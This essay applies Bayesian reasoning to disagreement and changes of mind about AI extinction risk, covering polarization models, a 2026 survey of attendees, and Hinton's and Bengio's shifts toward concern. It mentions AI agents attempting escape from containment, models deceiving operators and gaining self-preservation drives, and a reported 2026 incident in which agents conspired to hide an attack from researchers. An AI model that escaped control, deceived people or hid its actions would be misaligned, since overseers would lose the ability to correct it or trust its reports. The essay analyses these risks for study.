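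Walter's rise implies a ratio of about 25, as before, and Ruth's fall from 90 percent to 50 percent implies a ratio of 1/9. If they had both seen the same evidence and agreed on its ratio, they would have ended up here:

| | Before | After evidence with a ratio of 25 | After evidence with a ratio of 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter | 1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Ruth | 90% | 99.6% | 50% |

Whatever alarmed Walter should have made Ruth almost certain of catastrophe, and whatever reassured Ruth should have made Walter even calmer.

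*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) makes the same point about psychology experiments. Many psychologists had treated it as irrational for people to move away from each other after seeing the same evidence, but sometimes rational for them to move toward each other. The paper shows that Bayes' rule forbids both if there are two hypotheses and people agree on how probable the evidence is under each.

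*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) cites classic theorems which predict that people who learn from the same information will agree in the long run. But on a yes-or-no question, decisive evidence moves everyone close to 0 or close to 100 percent, so it would not lead a former sceptic and a former pessimist to agree on 35 percent.

### How opponents can still meet in the middle

Walter and Ruth may have seen different things. Perhaps he spent the year reading transcripts of AI agents deceiving their users, while she spent it with the engineers who catch them. If their evidence is distinct and each of them read it correctly, a bystander who has seen none of it should multiply the two ratios. Walter's is exactly 24.75 and Ruth's is one ninth, so the product is 2.75. If the bystander puts AI risk at 10 percent, her odds go from 1 to 9 to 2.75 to 9, and her estimate rises to about 23 percent.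 Walter's evidence alone would have raised it to 73 percent, and Ruth's alone would have lowered it to about 1 percent.

The 23 percent result lies between Walter's and Ruth's final figures only by coincidence. A bystander who started at 50 percent would end at 73 percent, higher than both of their figures.

Walter and Ruth may also have learned nothing about AI and simply split the difference out of respect for each other, which would put both at about 45 percent. Geoffrey Hinton similarly lowers his own estimate because other experts are less worried. Averaging can be sensible for Walter and Ruth, since each has discovered that an intelligent person disagrees. But a bystander who already knew their original figures could have worked out the average herself, so she has no reason to change her estimate when they announce it.

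The remaining possibility is that they saw the same evidence and read it differently. Jern and colleagues give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two onlookers agree that white has the stronger position. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is better. Both reason correctly from their beliefs about who is playing white.

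Something similar may have happened in a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Both groups became more certain of their original views about the safety of nuclear power. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters may have expected breakdowns and cared about whether plants could contain them, while the opponents may have regarded any breakdown as a sign of an unsafe plant. They claim only that the experiment can't rule out this explanation.

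A near miss with AI could lead people who disagree about the risk to agree. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that AI tries to escape human control and that containment fails. Walter and Ruth both think there is a 90 percent chance that containment would fail. Ruth is virtually certain that AI will try to escape, so she puts the overall chance of catastrophe at about 90 percent. Walter thinks there is only a 1.1 percent chance that it will try, so he puts the overall chance at about 1 percent.

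Then a company reports that one of its agents tried to escape and that its safeguards caught it. Walter and Ruth agree that an attempt like this is 60 times as likely if advanced AI will try to escape as if it won't, and that a catch is one-ninth as likely if containment will eventually fail as if it will hold. Both therefore lower their estimate of the chance that containment fails from 90 percent to 50 percent. Ruth's overall estimate falls to 50 percent. Walter now thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI will try to escape, so his overall estimate rises to 20 percent.

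Neither has made a mistake. They moved in opposite directions because they had different reasons to hope for safety. Walter was counting on AI not to try, and the report undermined that. Ruth's only hope was that containment would hold, and the report supported it. In terms of the earlier proof, they disagreed about how probable the report was given no catastrophe, because they had different ideas of how a catastrophe would be avoided.

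The bystander can no longer multiply 25 by 1/9, because there is only one report. She has to apply it to her own reasoning, and the result depends on how she arrived at 10 percent:

| Chance that AI will try to escape | Chance that containment will fail | AI risk before the report | AI risk after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 3% |

If she read in a newspaper only that Walter's and Ruth's views had moved closer together, she wouldn't know whether to raise or lower her estimate.

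The same report could also have moved their estimates further apart. Suppose Walter had been sure that AI would try to escape but had given containment only a 1 percent chance of failing. Suppose Ruth had been sure that containment would fail and 90 percent confident that AI would try to escape. The report would then have lowered Walter's estimate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and raised Ruth's from 90 percent to 99.8 percent. Jern and colleagues find that any structure of this kind that allows people to converge also allows them to diverge. When they assigned random probabilities to such structures, 5 to 12 percent of simulation trials produced divergence.

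Danenberg proves that people can diverge permanently even if they reason perfectly. Suppose two people treat two dangers as unrelated. One gives each danger a 20 percent chance and the other gives each an 80 percent chance. If they then learn only that the dangers are either both real or both imaginary, the first person should drop to 6 percent on each and the second should rise to 94 percent. More evidence of the same kind will never bring their estimates back together. People can therefore keep disagreeing about AI risk without anyone being unreasonable, and a compromise doesn't prove that both people have reasoned well.

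### When a second opinion adds something

When both people end up on the same side, their agreement is stronger evidence if each of them could have disagreed. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two students, Beth and Chad, who each answer five out of six logic questions correctly. A classmate who sees Beth's answer to a question should be 83 percent confident in it. Her confidence should rise to 96 percent if Chad works alone and gets the same answer, but stay at 83 percent if he blindly copied Beth.

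The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued that even a dependent opinion can add support if the person relied on the other critically, by checking either the answer or the reliability of whoever gave it. Barnett accepts that such checks matter, but explains their value by how predictable the agreement was in advance. If Chad copies Beth's answers but finds and corrects half of her mistakes, he will sometimes disagree with her. When he does agree, the answer is right about 91 percent of the time, better than Beth's answer alone but worse than two matching independent answers. If he checks her work but never changes anything, his agreement adds no support.

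In principle, agreement between opponents can be even stronger evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. Barnett supposes that Beth and Chad are contrarians who disagree as often as they can while each still gets five out of six questions right. They agree on the correct answer two-thirds of the time, and exactly one of them is right the rest of the time, so whenever they agree, they are right. Barnett concedes that this extreme case is unrealistic, but thinks that milder versions occur, for example when two people are weak in different subjects.

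This may be the best theoretical argument for the general claim about AI risk. If all of Walter's mistakes came from wanting AI to be harmless, and all of Ines's from wanting her warnings to be proved right, they would almost never make the same mistake. But many mistakes about AI have little to do with what anyone wants.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a demonstration of an AI model deceiving its operators. Such a demonstration has an 80 percent chance of appearing if the risk is serious, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't, because a badly designed test can produce the same behaviour. Everyone who sees it finds it convincing, including Walter and Ines, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the demonstration itself. A reader who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is serious should raise her estimate to 31 percent. If she counts Walter and Ines as two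 separate pieces of evidence, she will use a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16 and raise it to 64 percent.

Walter's scepticism helps if it makes him check more carefully. If he would accept every sound demonstration but reject half of the flawed ones, his agreement raises the ratio to 8 and the reader's estimate to 47 percent. In this example, an opposed starting point helps only by adding scrutiny, so its value depends on Walter's ability to detect the flaw. An economist who is eager to find a fault in a machine learning experiment may still not know where to look.

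### Variety of evidence

Philosophers of science have studied a more general version of this question. The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more than similar evidence does, but the thesis has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compared two positive reports from one instrument with positive reports from two independent instruments. They assumed that an unreliable instrument produces results at random. In one example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 percent, each instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive result 20 percent of the time. Two reports from the same instrument raise the probability to 80 percent, while reports from two instruments raise it to 77 percent. This happens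 because an unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the second report is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

But people who are wrong about AI seldom answer at random. A campaigner with a strong leaning will give the same warning every time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that diverse sources do better if unreliable sources are systematically biased. With a fixed bias and the same numbers as before, two reports from one source raise the probability of the hypothesis to only 65 percent, while reports from two independent sources still raise it to 77 percent.

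Sources can differ in why they might be wrong and in which aspect of a hypothesis they test. Claveau and Grenier modelled these differences separately in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. In their model, sources that shared no reasons for error always gave more support than sources that shared all of them. But testing different aspects of the hypothesis sometimes gave less support than testing the same aspect twice, even when the sources were probably reliable. They conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

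Even a biased source is sometimes worth consulting again. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider drug trials that may suffer from sponsorship bias. A biased trial is more likely to report that a drug works, but it can still report that the drug doesn't. If it still distinguishes good drugs from bad ones well enough, repeating the same kind of trial can give more support than running a different kind. Similarly, a concerned researcher who still responds to evidence may be worth consulting about a second experiment, even though her leaning hasn't changed.

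These models give qualified support to the idea that opposed starting points are valuable, because starting from opposite views removes some of the reasons two people might make the same mistake. But people with opposite leanings can still study the same few experiments.

### Which errors opposition rules out

One way to decide which differences matter is to list the ways two people could agree and still be wrong. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, proposes something similar for scientific experiments, using the botanist Robert Brown's work as an example. In 1827 Brown saw pollen grains from one plant species moving in water and suspected that the movement was peculiar to that species. He tried pollen from other plants and saw the same thing. He then saw it in powdered minerals too, which ruled out a vital force as the cause.

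Brown's experiments shared the water, the method of suspending the particles and many other possible sources of error, so they were far from independent. Schupbach argues that they were still diverse in the way that mattered, because each one ruled out a rival explanation that earlier experiments had left open. Ruling out other explanations took further experiments with other liquids, containers and lighting, and almost eighty years passed before Einstein explained the movement in terms of molecules.

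Agreement between Walter and Ines has rival explanations too, and their opposed starting points rule out only some of them.

| Why they might agree and both be wrong | Do opposed starting points help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| They began with the same prior | Yes | Knowing what each believed before hearing the arguments |
| They had the same motive | Yes, if their interests were opposed as well as their opinions | Knowing who pays them and whom they want to please |
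| They saw the same misleading demonstration | Only if the sceptic would have spotted the flaw | A second result from a different kind of experiment |
| They read the same flawed argument | Only if the sceptic would have spotted the flaw | A case for the conclusion that doesn't use that argument |
| They answered the same loaded question | No | The same answer to a differently worded question |
| One of them influenced the other | No | Written estimates from before they spoke |

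People with opposed opinions can share a motive. A campaigner who wants AI companies shut down and an executive who wants investment may disagree about almost everything, but both gain when people believe that AI is extraordinarily powerful. If they agree that it is, their disagreement about other things adds little reason to believe them.

The wording of a question can also account for much of the agreement. Suppose an interviewer asks Walter and Ines whether people could control a machine that outsmarted them in every respect and wanted to be free. Both may say no. But Walter was calm because he doubted that anyone would build such a machine soon, or that it would want anything, and he has to set both doubts aside to answer the question.

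Influence is the hardest of these problems to detect, because a sceptic usually changes his mind after talking to someone. Barnett considers a case in which Beth invents an argument and Chad finds it convincing. How much evidence Chad's agreement provides depends on how likely Beth was to persuade him with a good argument and how likely with a bad one. An observer has to estimate both without taking into account that Beth succeeded. If Beth is so charismatic that she would have persuaded him either way, his agreement adds almost no evidence, however strongly he disagreed with her the day before.

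### Agreement among people who already agree

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The question covered every cause of catastrophe, so the figures aren't estimates of AI risk alone. Respondents also interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10 percent and gave permanent disempowerment a significant chance, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

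The answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the middle half ran from 14 to 50 percent. The attendees therefore agreed that the danger was far from negligible, but not on how large it was. That much agreement was predictable from the guest list, since the organisers acknowledged that the sample probably leaned toward people who already thought these risks deserved attention.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought the problem was more serious. He argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of that group promoting some of those ideas, and then polled them. Presenting the results as the views of leaders and key thinkers in AI safety, he said, made an echo chamber look like a consensus. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

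One of the organisers replied that selecting people with broadly similar views was fair for an event about existential risk. The organisers had recommended some memos at first but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and the memos about dangers from aligned AI received many votes. The organiser thought that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, but didn't have full data to confirm this. The organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought Kulveit had overstated it.

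The complaint about the memos applies mainly to the attendees' priorities. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort put into preventing people from using AI to seize power, the topic Kulveit said the memos had promoted. The organisers could test his explanation by comparing people's answers before and after they read the memos. The complaint about invitations also applies to the 25 percent median, and changing the reading list would not fix that problem.

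The 25 percent median, like Ines's warnings, may be correct, but it should hardly change the estimate of a bystander who already knew that such people tend to be worried. She would have learned much more from a median of 2 percent.

The survey's organisers were surprised that attendees, on average, leaned slightly toward spending less effort on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, with a mean of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. The question asked what should get more or less effort at the margin, and Kulveit suggested that some respondents may have assumed the total effort was fixed, so they had to mark some areas down to offset those they had marked up. If so, the result may not be a sign that concerned people were becoming less worried.

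## Hinton and Bengio's move toward concern

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to the subject of existential risk after decades spent making neural networks more capable. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. In the first half of 2023, both began to warn that the technology could lead to human extinction. Both have described what they used to believe, so a reader can check their cases against the five premises.

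### How Hinton changed his mind

Hinton's old view was mainly about timing. In September 2026 he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report of the interview. Hinton had taken up neural networks to understand how the brain works, and until the start of 2023 he thought artificial networks would improve as engineers made them more like real ones. His early estimate was long because he thought there was still a long way to go in doing that.

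Two things changed Hinton's mind. One was what language models could do. In May 2023 he said that models like GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, were starting to do commonsense reasoning, as Brown reported. He had tried GPT-4 on a puzzle about a house with blue, white and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. He was also impressed that, by his estimate, the model had only about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a human brain, yet contained about a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person has.

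The other was the failure of his own attempt, in his last years at Google, to design learning methods that a brain could plausibly use. The methods worked in small networks, but in large ones they fell well behind backpropagation, the standard method for training networks on digital computers. Hinton had assumed that his methods were at fault, but then it occurred to him that digital networks might simply learn better than brains do. He says this was when he suddenly changed his mind about how soon superintelligence would arrive. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he said it was "a time of huge uncertainty" and that he was just sounding the alarm.

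Those failed experiments make him a more credible witness, because they gave him evidence that few others had and the result disappointed him. But they are evidence about how well machines learn, and so about timing.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly because he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI. By his own account, he had changed his mind about them only a few months earlier.

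Hinton's earlier view on goals is harder to establish. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people, as the journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He seems not to have examined the question of goals, so his change of mind about it is less informative than his change of mind about timing, where he gave up a worked-out view.

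### Why digital networks can share what they learn

Hinton's best-known argument explains why he thinks digital intelligence could outstrip the biological kind. It has four steps:

1. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection.
2. A digital computer stores these numbers exactly, so the network behaves the same way on any machine that runs it. A company can therefore run thousands of identical copies.
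3. Each copy can study different material. From its own errors, the training program works out how every weight should change.
4. The program averages these changes across all the copies and gives every copy the same update. The copies stay identical, and each now has the benefit of material that only the others saw.

Suppose two copies share a weight of 0.50. The first copy's material would raise it by 0.04, and the second copy's would lower it by 0.02. The average is a rise of 0.01, so both copies now use 0.51. A large system does this for every weight at once.

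People can't learn by copying each other's connection strengths. Each brain has its own neurons, wired in its own way, so the strengths that store a fact in one brain would be useless in another. People have to put what they know into words instead. Bengio uses the same argument in his essay and gives the rate of speech as 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 13,000 years, while a link carrying one gigabyte per second would transfer them in 33 minutes.

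This comparison somewhat overstates the computers' advantage. A good teacher doesn't need to pass on everything she knows, because she picks out what matters and relies on what her pupil already understands. Training a large model also takes megawatts of power, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. Even so, the gap in bandwidth is so large that computers probably still have an advantage after accounting for both points.

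The argument is mainly about speed. If copies of an AI system can pool what they learn, the system can improve much faster than any person, and there is no reason to expect it to stop at the human level. That makes powerful AI likely to arrive sooner and to be more capable when it does.

Hinton's argument about fast learning has no bearing on a system's goals, because a fast learner could have good goals, bad ones or none. Digital copying could make containment harder in some ways and easier in others. Hinton points out that a digital network can outlast its hardware, since anyone with the weights can run it again elsewhere, and this would make an escaped system hard to destroy. But exact copying also lets engineers restore an earlier version of a network or test thousands of copies in different situations before releasing one, neither of which is possible with a person. Someone could accept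 every step of Hinton's argument and still expect people to stay in control.

Engineers had been training identical copies of a model in parallel for years before 2023. In 2023, Hinton became convinced that this advantage over brains mattered because a new model performed so well. A reader who has already taken GPT-4's surprising abilities into account may therefore count the same evidence twice by treating the copying argument as separate news.

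### Hinton's arguments about goals and containment

Hinton's worries about goals rest on separate reasoning. In May 2023 he worried most that someone would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, the intermediate aims a system adopts on the way to its main one, because such a system would soon realise that more control helps with almost any goal. By 2026 he was giving more detailed versions. In one, reported in Ma's (2026) Fortune article *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, an AI has the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really intelligent one would understand that its makers wanted less carbon dioxide for the sake of people.

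In this example, greater intelligence makes AI safer because a smarter system is less likely to misunderstand its instructions. Hinton still worries that a system could understand them and take control anyway, because control is the way to get things done. He thinks more intelligence would help if the system cared mainly about human well-being, but that today's systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal they have.

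Hinton also points to a July 2026 attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been told to exploit a software flaw, and according to Hinton they worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide their actions from the researchers. The attack is better evidence about AI systems' goals than anything he had in 2023. It is also public, so someone who has read about it gains little from learning that it worries Hinton.

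Hinton argues about containment largely by analogy. He compares supervising a far more intelligent system to asking a five-year-old to supervise an adult, and says that nature has few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. One exception he gives is a baby, which can influence its mother because evolution has shaped her to respond. The analogy shows why nobody should take control for granted, but it is weak evidence that control will fail, because nature also has no examples of a less intelligent creature designing a more intelligent one and testing it before release.

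AI safety researchers had made much the same arguments about subgoals and control for years, and Hinton's special expertise is in how networks learn, not in those subjects.

### Hinton's two estimates

News reports usually give Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity as 10 to 20 percent. In 2024 he explained that he thought the risk was more than 50 percent, but gave the lower figure to allow for the opinions of everybody he knew.

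Allowing for other people's opinions is reasonable, but it can mislead anyone who then combines his figure with theirs. Suppose three experts, Dora, Emil and Faye, privately put the risk at 51, 6 and 3 percent. A reader who trusts them equally and averages their private figures would get 20 percent. But Dora has already talked to the other two, so she announces that average as her own figure. If Emil and Faye announce their private figures, the reader averages 20, 6 and 3 and gets about 10 percent. This roughly halves her estimate, because she has counted Emil and Faye twice, once directly and once through Dora.

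If all three experts did as Dora does, they would all announce 20 percent. The average would be right, but the reader couldn't tell that their own judgments ran from 3 to 51 percent, and she would probably trust the figure too much.

A reader who wants to weigh Hinton's opinion against that of a sceptic such as LeCun needs Hinton's private estimate. His public estimate is more useful to someone who plans to consult nobody else.

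Hinton's private estimate of more than 50 percent is hard to interpret. He has said that he tends to be slightly depressive, and that 50 percent is a good number because "we haven't got a clue". Someone who gives 50 percent because he has no idea is not reporting any evidence, so his answer should not change a reader's estimate. A number above 50 percent suggests that he sees reasons to expect the worst, which doesn't quite fit with having no clue.

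Hinton describes his earlier view in years, not as a probability of catastrophe, so his later figure has no starting figure to be compared with. A reader therefore can't infer the strength of his evidence from the size of his shift, the way she could with Walter, who went from 1 percent to 20 percent.

### What Hinton said in autumn 2026

*Newsnight*'s presenter asked Hinton about a claim by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. Hinton replied that 10 percent didn't seem unreasonable, that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, and that it would be silly to say only 1 percent. The figure is similar to his usual estimate, but that estimate covers the "coming decades," a longer period. If the danger stayed the same from year to year, a 10 percent chance in ten years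 would amount to 27 percent in thirty.

A few days later he told ABC Radio in Australia that the honest range was well above 1 percent and well below 99 percent, and that experts were relying on instinct (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had an obvious interest in disputing this. He said that Hinton's predictions had all been wrong and that the 10 to 20 percent figure was "not grounded on science". According to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton answered in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The bus comparison explains why a 10 percent risk would matter, but it doesn't show that the risk is 10 percent. Hinton himself says the experts are guessing,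 so he and Huang disagree less about the basis for the figure than they seem to.

Later that month the newspaper El País used a much lower figure in a headline. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him as saying that he was not a doomer and that there was "a 1% chance it will destroy us". To lower his estimate from 10 percent to 1 percent, Hinton would have needed evidence 11 times as likely if the risk is low as if it is high, and none of his other statements that autumn suggests he had found any. He had called 1 percent silly six weeks before, and four weeks afterwards he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He more likely misspoke or was quoted out of context than changed his mind. Anyone who saw only the headline could easily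 have listed him among the concerned researchers who had become more hopeful.

Hinton's position on policy has changed more than his view of the danger. In 2023 he thought that halting AI development might be rational but would never happen. In September 2026 he told ABC Radio that it would be foolish to build systems smarter than people before anyone knew how to control them. That month he also said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In an October interview he argued that AI development neither could nor should stop, but that companies should have to prove a system safe before releasing it, as drug companies do. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of that interview, reports that he said perhaps one or two years remain to prepare. In November Kennedy placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI down.

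He may mean that companies should keep developing useful systems while holding back from superhuman ones, which would make his statements consistent. But a journalist could accurately quote him as either a supporter or an opponent of AI development, and readers couldn't tell from either quotation how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

Bengio knew the arguments for concern well before he accepted them. In 2019 he read a draft of the book *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. One of Bengio's students, David Krueger, was also worried and told him why. Bengio writes that he understood Russell's argument intellectually but still believed AI research was on a good course. He expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and he expected society to benefit from weaker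 systems long before then. He also thought it would be difficult to design safety mechanisms for machines that would probably look nothing like those in his laboratory.

It isn't certain how strongly Bengio expressed his earlier scepticism about AI risk, and he may have been less sceptical than people remember. In an April 2026 interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that Bengio had told the New York Times in 2019 that fears of losing control of AI were delusional, or at least ridiculous. Bengio denied saying "delusional" and thought "ridiculous" had referred to the *Terminator* films (*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, 2026).

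When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. It could still produce incoherent answers, which suggested that it was a long way from the deliberate, step-by-step reasoning that psychologists call "system 2" thinking. His own research aimed to give neural networks this ability. But within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. The system had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, and he thought its makers had probably achieved this with more computing power, longer training and more or better data, not with any new principle. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning.

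Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, but he concluded with 90 percent confidence that it was 5 to 20 years away. Suppose he would previously have given a generous 10 percent chance to its arriving within 20 years. Going from 10 percent to 90 percent would take evidence 81 times as likely if human-level AI was near as if it was far away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were surprising, but perhaps not enough to be evidence that strong. It seems more likely that his earlier estimate had never received much scrutiny, and that part of the shift corrected an old mistake.

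He read more about AI safety only after revising his timeline, and then reached what he calls a critically important conclusion, that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He didn't need new evidence for this, because the problem already existed in 2019, when he thought there was plenty of time to solve it.

### The defences Bengio describes

Bengio doesn't attribute his change of mind to evidence alone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had been hiding behind the belief that the danger was far off, because he was working to make AI smarter and people want to feel good about their work. He calls this motivated cognition, by which he means that people keep certain thoughts from arising at all if those thoughts threaten their self-image. He thinks money had nothing to do with it.

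Bengio doubts that reason alone can overcome such a defence. He thinks most people need another emotion to do so, and his was love for his children and grandchild. Pomeroy and Whiting report in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* that he thought about his grandchild, then a year old, and wondered whether the boy would have a life in 20 years' time and whether he would live in a democracy.

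This complicates the premise that evidence or argument caused the change. Bengio would have loved his grandchild just as much if AI were harmless, so his love is not evidence of danger. But it could have helped him weigh the evidence properly by making him willing to face what he had been avoiding.

Fear for a child might also make a parent see a danger that isn't there, and Bengio accepts that biases probably still affect his thinking. But he first looked for reassurance, talking to people who thought everything would be fine in the hope that somebody could answer his worries. By his account, those conversations helped him understand the arguments but didn't convince him. He has also answered common objections in the FAQ that contains his four-part poll. This doesn't prove that he weighed the objections fairly, but someone carried away by emotion would be less likely to seek out opposing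 views.

Bengio's explanation of sceptics' views is less useful in arguments with the sceptics themselves. Wiblin pointed out that sceptics explain concern about AI in a similar way, saying that worried people have read too much science fiction or want to believe their safety work is important. Wiblin finds that account of his own views unpersuasive, so he doesn't expect Bengio's account to persuade sceptics. Bengio agreed that the only honest approach is to consider each argument in turn, and added that he and Wiblin might be wrong.

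Still, the defences strengthen Bengio's case in one respect, because they show that he leaned strongly against concern after reading the arguments for it. He is therefore a better example than Hinton on the first premise, even though avoiding the subject had done more than any counterargument to keep him on the other side.

### Scientist AI

By January 2026, Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin", according to Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how anyone could fix the problem. Now he was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. The reason was Scientist AI, a proposal he is developing at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025.

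Companies train today's language models first to imitate what people write, and then to produce answers that people reward. Bengio thinks the first stage can teach a model humanlike drives, such as self-preservation, and that the second teaches it to please its judges, even by deceiving them. He wants to train a model to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

To make this possible, his team would label the training data. The model would treat a mathematical proof or a scientific measurement as a fact, but would treat most writing only as a record that somebody said something, and would have to explain why they said it. If thousands of web pages claim that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that thousands of people believe something false. Bengio thinks the resulting system would have no preferences about the state of the world.

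The system could then act as a guard, estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Bengio hopes people could later build an agent from the same predictor by using it to predict which actions would probably achieve a goal safely.

He attributed his growing optimism to about eight months of mathematical work, which turned intuitions he had held for almost two years into precise conditions. If training meets those conditions, he said, the probability that the AI will do something bad of its own accord is vanishingly small. The guarantee doesn't cover bad things that people tell it to do.

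Wiblin asked why the leading companies weren't already investing heavily in the method if it really produced more capable systems. Bengio answered that they were preoccupied with short-term competition and that he had not yet published the mathematics. Linch, a commenter on the interview, was more worried about how such a system would fare against rivals that act directly. In his example, one army has a machine that answers questions about where to aim, and the other has one that simply starts shooting. He also didn't see how a system trained only to predict could match one trained to act.

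Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought the idea was more promising if governments first banned superintelligence. Without a ban, he expected that most people would never ask a Scientist AI whether their plans were safe, and that many would ask it how to build a superintelligence. Funding is another obstacle, because LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026 and training a model to match the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio told Fortune that few people who work on catastrophic risk share his confidence.

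Although Bengio was a leading voice of concern, his new optimism may deserve less weight than Ines's unexpected reassurance, because his leanings had changed since 2023. He invented the method himself, and he leads LawZero, which has to raise money for it. The Fortune interview appeared on the day LawZero announced its board. He has also said that deciding to act saved him from his anxiety, and a person who feels better after starting work on a problem may come to think it more soluble.

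His optimism in 2026 is in line with his pride in his work, whereas his alarm in 2023 went against it. By the standard he applies to his own past, the optimism therefore deserves closer scrutiny than the alarm. It may still be right, but the case for it has to rest mostly on the mathematics, and until he published that, outsiders had little besides his word.

### Hopeful about a method and worried about the outcome

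In November 2026, ten months after declaring his optimism, Bengio was issuing warnings again. CBS News headlined an interview with him *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. This doesn't necessarily mark a second reversal. As with his warning in September, he can be hopeful about a safe design and still fear that the world won't adopt it.

Some invented figures show how he could become far more optimistic about the science while staying almost as worried about the future. Suppose that at the start of 2025 he saw a 10 percent chance that anyone would find a safe method in time, and a 50 percent chance that the leading companies would adopt it if someone did. The chance of ending up with a safe method in use was then 5 percent. By late 2026 he might put the chance of finding one at 60 percent but, having watched the companies race, the chance of adoption at only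 10 percent. The overall chance would then be 6 percent.

Part of his fear has also moved to a different danger. In April 2026 he said that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably even more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he now saw a way to avoid losing control. Such a dictatorship would leave some people in charge, so it isn't AI risk in the strict sense. His estimate of AI risk in that sense may well have fallen while his overall alarm stayed the same.

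Separating the method from the outcome doesn't remove all the tension, because in January he also expressed hope about the outcome. He said he was increasingly confident that his method could be ready in a reasonable number of years, perhaps soon enough to have an effect before misaligned systems became too powerful. In November he emphasized the race. He attached no probability to either statement, so it is unclear whether he had become less hopeful or was simply answering a different interviewer.

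### What the two cases have in common

Hinton and Bengio each describe a change on all four of the questions inside AI risk, but by different routes:

| Question | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | From 30–50 years to ten or less | From decades or centuries to 5–20 years |
| Goals | Gave up an assumption that smarter networks would be good | Began to take seriously an argument he already knew |
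| Containment | Thinks nobody knows how to keep control | Thought the same in 2023, but now sees a possible method |
| Policy | Wants proof of safety before release | Wants treaties, and no use of untrusted AI to design its successors |

Hinton and Bengio first changed their views on how soon powerful AI might arrive, and this led them to change their other views. Neither had much reason to ask whether anyone could control powerful AI while it seemed far off, but the question became urgent once it seemed close, even though the evidence about control had barely changed.

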